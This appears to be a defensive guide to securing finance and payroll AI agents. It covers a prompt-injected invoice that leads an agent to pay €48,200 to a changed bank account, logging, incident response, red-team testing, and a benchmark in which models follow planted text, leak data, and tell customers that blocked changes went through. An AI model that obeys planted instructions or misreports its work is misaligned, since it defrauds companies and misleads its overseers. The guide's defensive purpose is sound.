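If a review costs €10 of working time, the last alert isn't worth reviewing. The company has to add up related invoices before ranking them, or invoices split into smaller amounts will end up at the bottom. It can treat a model's score as a probability only if the score matches past results. For example, about 4% of past alerts scored at about 4% should have turned out to be fraud. A changed bank account should not enter this ranking, because a fixed rule already holds the payment.

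Alerts don't show which frauds the model missed, so reviewers should also audit a random sample of the invoices that went through without review. These audits can reduce the total amount of human review. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), software may handle transactions alone only after audits have produced enough evidence that this is safe. On one public payment dataset, people reviewed 27.0% of transactions at an audit rate of 5%, but only 23.2% at a rate of 10%. At higher rates, the audits themselves became the main burden, and the total rose to 37.6% at a rate of 30%.

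The company can test its reviewers as Anthropic's study did, by adding a few invented fraudulent invoices to the queue each month and blocking payment on those invoices in advance. If reviewers miss many of them, shorter queues or better screens will probably help more than another reminder to be careful.

### A log that can reconstruct an action

When a fraud gets through, investigators need to find out which text misled the agent and which control failed. An ordinary ERP change history won't contain this, because it records the change but not what the model read beforehand. For the €48,200 invoice, the log should contain at least the following:

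| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| User | Accounts payable, scheduled mailbox run | Who or what started the task? |
| Agent | invoice-entry, copy 3 | Did an agent or a clerk act? |
| Model version | Exact model name, instructions version 14 | Can testers repeat the run? |
| Retrieved records | Email 88213, supplier 10387 (version 52), order 4500071 (version 3) | Where did the false information come from? |
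| Tool arguments | Pay 10387, €48,200, ACCT-M94 | What exactly did the agent try to do? |
| Rule applied | Bank-account match, version 7: hold | Did the gate work? |
| Approver | None | Who accepted the risk? |

Each entry also needs a timestamp, a number that links the steps of one task, and the result that the ERP system returned. The versions matter because the supplier record may have changed again by the time anyone investigates. Software outside the model has to write the log. Hossain and colleagues' recorder, for instance, captures the actual calls, their arguments and their effects rather than the agent's description of them.

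A log that copies everything the agent read would soon become a second payroll database, probably with weaker access rules than the first. A better log stores a pointer, such as "salary record 7741, version 9", and leaves the salary in the ERP system. An investigator who opens the pointer must then pass the normal permission check. This works only if the ERP system keeps old versions of its records. The log can show bank accounts as tokens, but a hashed salary would be even easier to guess than a hashed Social Security number.

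Personal data is harder to remove from conversations, since an employee may type a colleague's salary into a question. The company can keep full conversations in a separate encrypted store, delete them after a few months and require two people to open one.

The log also has to survive an intruder. Agents and ordinary administrators should be able to add entries but never change or delete them. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, which exposes later changes in the same way as the linked hashes in a signed workflow:

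*L*ᵢ = *H*(entryᵢ ∥ *L*ᵢ₋₁)

An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the company should send the latest hash to an outside system every hour or so.

Someone also has to check the log before anything goes wrong. *AI Agents Accessed Corporate Data Without Detection, India Warns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a warning to this effect from CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team. Useful triggers for an alarm include an invoice agent opening payroll records, an agent reading the records of far more suppliers than usual, and a sudden rise in calls that a gate refuses.

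### Responding to a manipulated agent

If the company has paid the €48,200 and the real supplier sends a reminder, the company calls its bank first. At the same time, it freezes all unpaid invoices to ACCT-M94 and all payments to recently changed accounts. It may have to stop the entire next payment run until it knows how far the fraud goes.

Next the company revokes the agent's access, because login tokens can remain valid after the agent is switched off, for up to four hours with outside agents in Workday. If the company can't cancel a token, it can block the agent at the gateway. It should also replace the keys of any connector involved. Before cleaning up, it has to save the logs, the original email and the contents of any document store the agent used.

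Investigators can then find what else the attacker reached by searching the log for every task that read the same email, every payment to the same account and every change the agent made after the email arrived. They restore the supplier's old bank details from an earlier version of the record and check them by phone.

To reverse the postings, the accountant restores the debt to the supplier and records the stolen €48,200 as a claim against the bank or an insurer, or as a loss if there is nobody to claim from. Simply cancelling the payment in the ledger would overstate the bank balance in the books by that amount, because the money has left the account. The original entry stays, with a note that explains the correction.

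The company has to restore a model only if the attacker changed it or its examples. An invoice that misleads an agent normally doesn't change the model, but the agent may have saved a false fact in its memory or in a shared folder. After the repair, it makes sense to let the agent resume reading first, then writing drafts, and only later preparing payments.

Payroll needs a separate plan because employees can't wait for an investigation to finish before they are paid. If an attack happens shortly before payday, the company can pay employees the same net amount as last month, using the accounts in last month's bank file, and correct any differences later. It should test this process at least once without the AI components.

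### Testing attacks and useful work together

Each test needs to measure both the attack success rate and the share of ordinary work that the component still does correctly, because an agent could reduce the attack success rate to zero by refusing every request.

| Component | Attacks to include | Useful work to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Hidden text, misleading layouts, forged records | Fields read correctly |
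| Scoring model | Split and delayed invoices, false labels | Frauds found per 100 reviews |
| Assistant | Questions about other people's pay, planted text, image links | Permitted questions answered correctly |
| Agent | Planted instructions, claimed approvals, general tools | Invoices completed without help |
| Connector | Changed descriptions, extra data in a request | Valid requests that go through |
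| Gate and reviewers | Changed accounts without a phone call, invented frauds | Honest invoices paid on time |

The attacks used in testing have to adapt to the defences, as AutoDojo's did. Commercial and open-source attack services can do part of this work, but GreyZone's results show that they miss a lot. Each of the four services succeeded in 21.0% to 25.4% of its runs. Together they broke 18 of the 46 scenarios, only three more than the best single service. None succeeded in the banking, smart home or server-management applications, and the results don't show whether those agents were secure or the attacks were poor. The agents also ran on older, small models.

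A short test proves very little even if every attack fails. If *n* independent attempts produce no success, the true success rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

at 95% confidence. GreyZone's invoice attack failed in all 12 runs, which leaves room for a success rate of up to 22%. After 300 failures the limit is about 1%, but only for attacks of the kind tested. Runs are cheap enough for this, since Zhou and colleagues put the model cost of one service at two cents or less per run.

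A repaired system needs to be tested against attacks its developers haven't seen. After Anthropic strengthened its automatic check for the coding agent, the safety organisation Apollo Research tested the check on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received. The check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Retesting only the old failures would not have revealed these new misses.

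### Nineteen models in a simulated company

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested current models in October 2026 on tasks close to ordinary office work. Eon's product Era generates a fictional company with its records and copies the interfaces of real business software. The benchmark uses ten systems, including Salesforce, Slack and the HR system Deel, but no accounting system. Agents could attempt any change, and a gateway recorded and blocked each one.

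The 41 tasks were normal requests, each with one feature that might mislead an agent. In one task, a customer claimed in a support ticket comment that the company had approved a 20% credit, but staff had recorded that it hadn't. For some tasks, the team added a version in which the request was proper, so that a model could not score well by always refusing.

The 19 models ran each task three times, and 918 of the 2,304 runs with an answer (40%) contained a violation. The most frequent were false claims (290 runs), following planted text (266) and sending sensitive data to the wrong people (249). The table compares the four best models with the worst:

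| Model | Runs with a violation | Correct runs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26 | 81 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 | 88 | 8 |
| Nova Pro | 28 | 30 | 64 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29 | 78 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 67 | 45 | 10 |

The violation counts of the first four are too close to rank, but Nova Pro completed far less of its work. A company that looked only at violations might have chosen it.

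False reports of success are especially troublesome in accounting. In a typical case, the gateway refused a change, but the model reported to the customer that the change had gone through. A payroll agent that did this might report a corrected salary while the old one stayed in the system. Ordinary code should therefore check the record whenever an agent reports that a task is done.

The results also varied by type of work. GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 18 runs on refunds and orders but 12 in 36 runs on confidential fields and planted documents. Claude Opus 5.5 had 12 violations in the first group and 3 in the second. A good result in customer service is therefore weak evidence about payroll, and the benchmark has only two HR tasks. It also uses fixed planted texts, so adaptive attacks would probably succeed more often. On the other hand, no company should run a finance agent the way the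 benchmark did, with no security instructions for most tasks and no human approval.

### Financial controls under US law

US law has no separate standard for AI in accounting, so the same rules apply whether a clerk or an AI agent releases a payment. Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act requires companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. Their internal controls must give reasonable assurance that transactions and access to assets follow management's authorisation, and they must compare recorded assets with the real ones at reasonable intervals.

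Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify the company's reports and state that they are responsible for its controls. Section 404 requires management to assess the controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion on them. Managers can't assess the controls on an AI component without evidence of what it was allowed to do and what it did, so the log and test results become part of the audit.

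The loss of €48,200 is too small to distort a large company's accounts. The weakness behind it may still be serious, because auditors also consider how large an error the weakness could have allowed.

### Personal data under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers payroll data, job applications and the details of individuals at suppliers. Article 5 limits personal data to what a stated purpose requires and limits how long a company may keep it. These limits apply to prompts, search indexes and logs as much as to the payroll table. If an outside vendor processes the data, Article 28 requires a contract that binds the vendor to the company's instructions.

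Article 32 of the GDPR requires security that suits the risk, including regular tests of whether it works. If a salary list leaks, Article 33 gives the company 72 hours after it becomes aware of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The European Commission proposed in 2025 to extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notification only for high-risk breaches, so companies should check which deadline applies. Under Article 34, the company must also tell the employees if the risk to them is high.

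Two other articles matter before a system goes live. Article 35 requires a written assessment of uses likely to pose a high risk to people. Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. It probably covers software that rejects job applicants by itself, but normally not software that holds a supplier's invoice for a day.

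### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists these uses. Point 4 covers AI systems used to recruit people, to make decisions about working conditions, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on personal behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples for recruitment, such as ranking CVs, scoring applicants' answers and running background checks.

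| Use | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking or filtering job applicants | Yes | Recruitment |
| Recommending promotions, dismissals or individual bonuses | Yes | Decisions about employment terms |
| Calculating pay from contracts and recorded hours | No | The system applies terms that people have already set |
| Answering new employees' questions about company policy | No | No effect on access to work |
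| Scoring supplier invoices for fraud | No | Not on the list |
| Comparing suppliers' offers | No | It evaluates the offer, not a person |

How a system is used can change whether it counts as high-risk. The Commission warns that software for comparing offers may become high-risk if in practice it selects or excludes a self-employed person. Annex III exempts financial fraud detection only from its rule on credit scoring, so a model that rates individual employees by how suspicious their expense claims look might still count as monitoring workers.

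An AI system can be high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, notes that it is enough for the tool to materially influence an employment decision. The law firm Hogan Lovells adds that the exceptions, such as the one for narrow procedural tasks, never apply to systems that profile people.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. The Act's duties for these uses were due to start in August 2026, but according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard they now start on 2 December 2027. From that date, Article 26 will require employers to have trained people with real authority oversee a high-risk system, to keep its logs for at least six months and to tell workers before using it. Article 15 requires the system's provider to protect it against poisoned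 training data and inputs designed to mislead the model. A company that buys recruiting software in 2026 will probably still be using it when the duties start, so it should ask the vendor for test results on both kinds of attack before signing.
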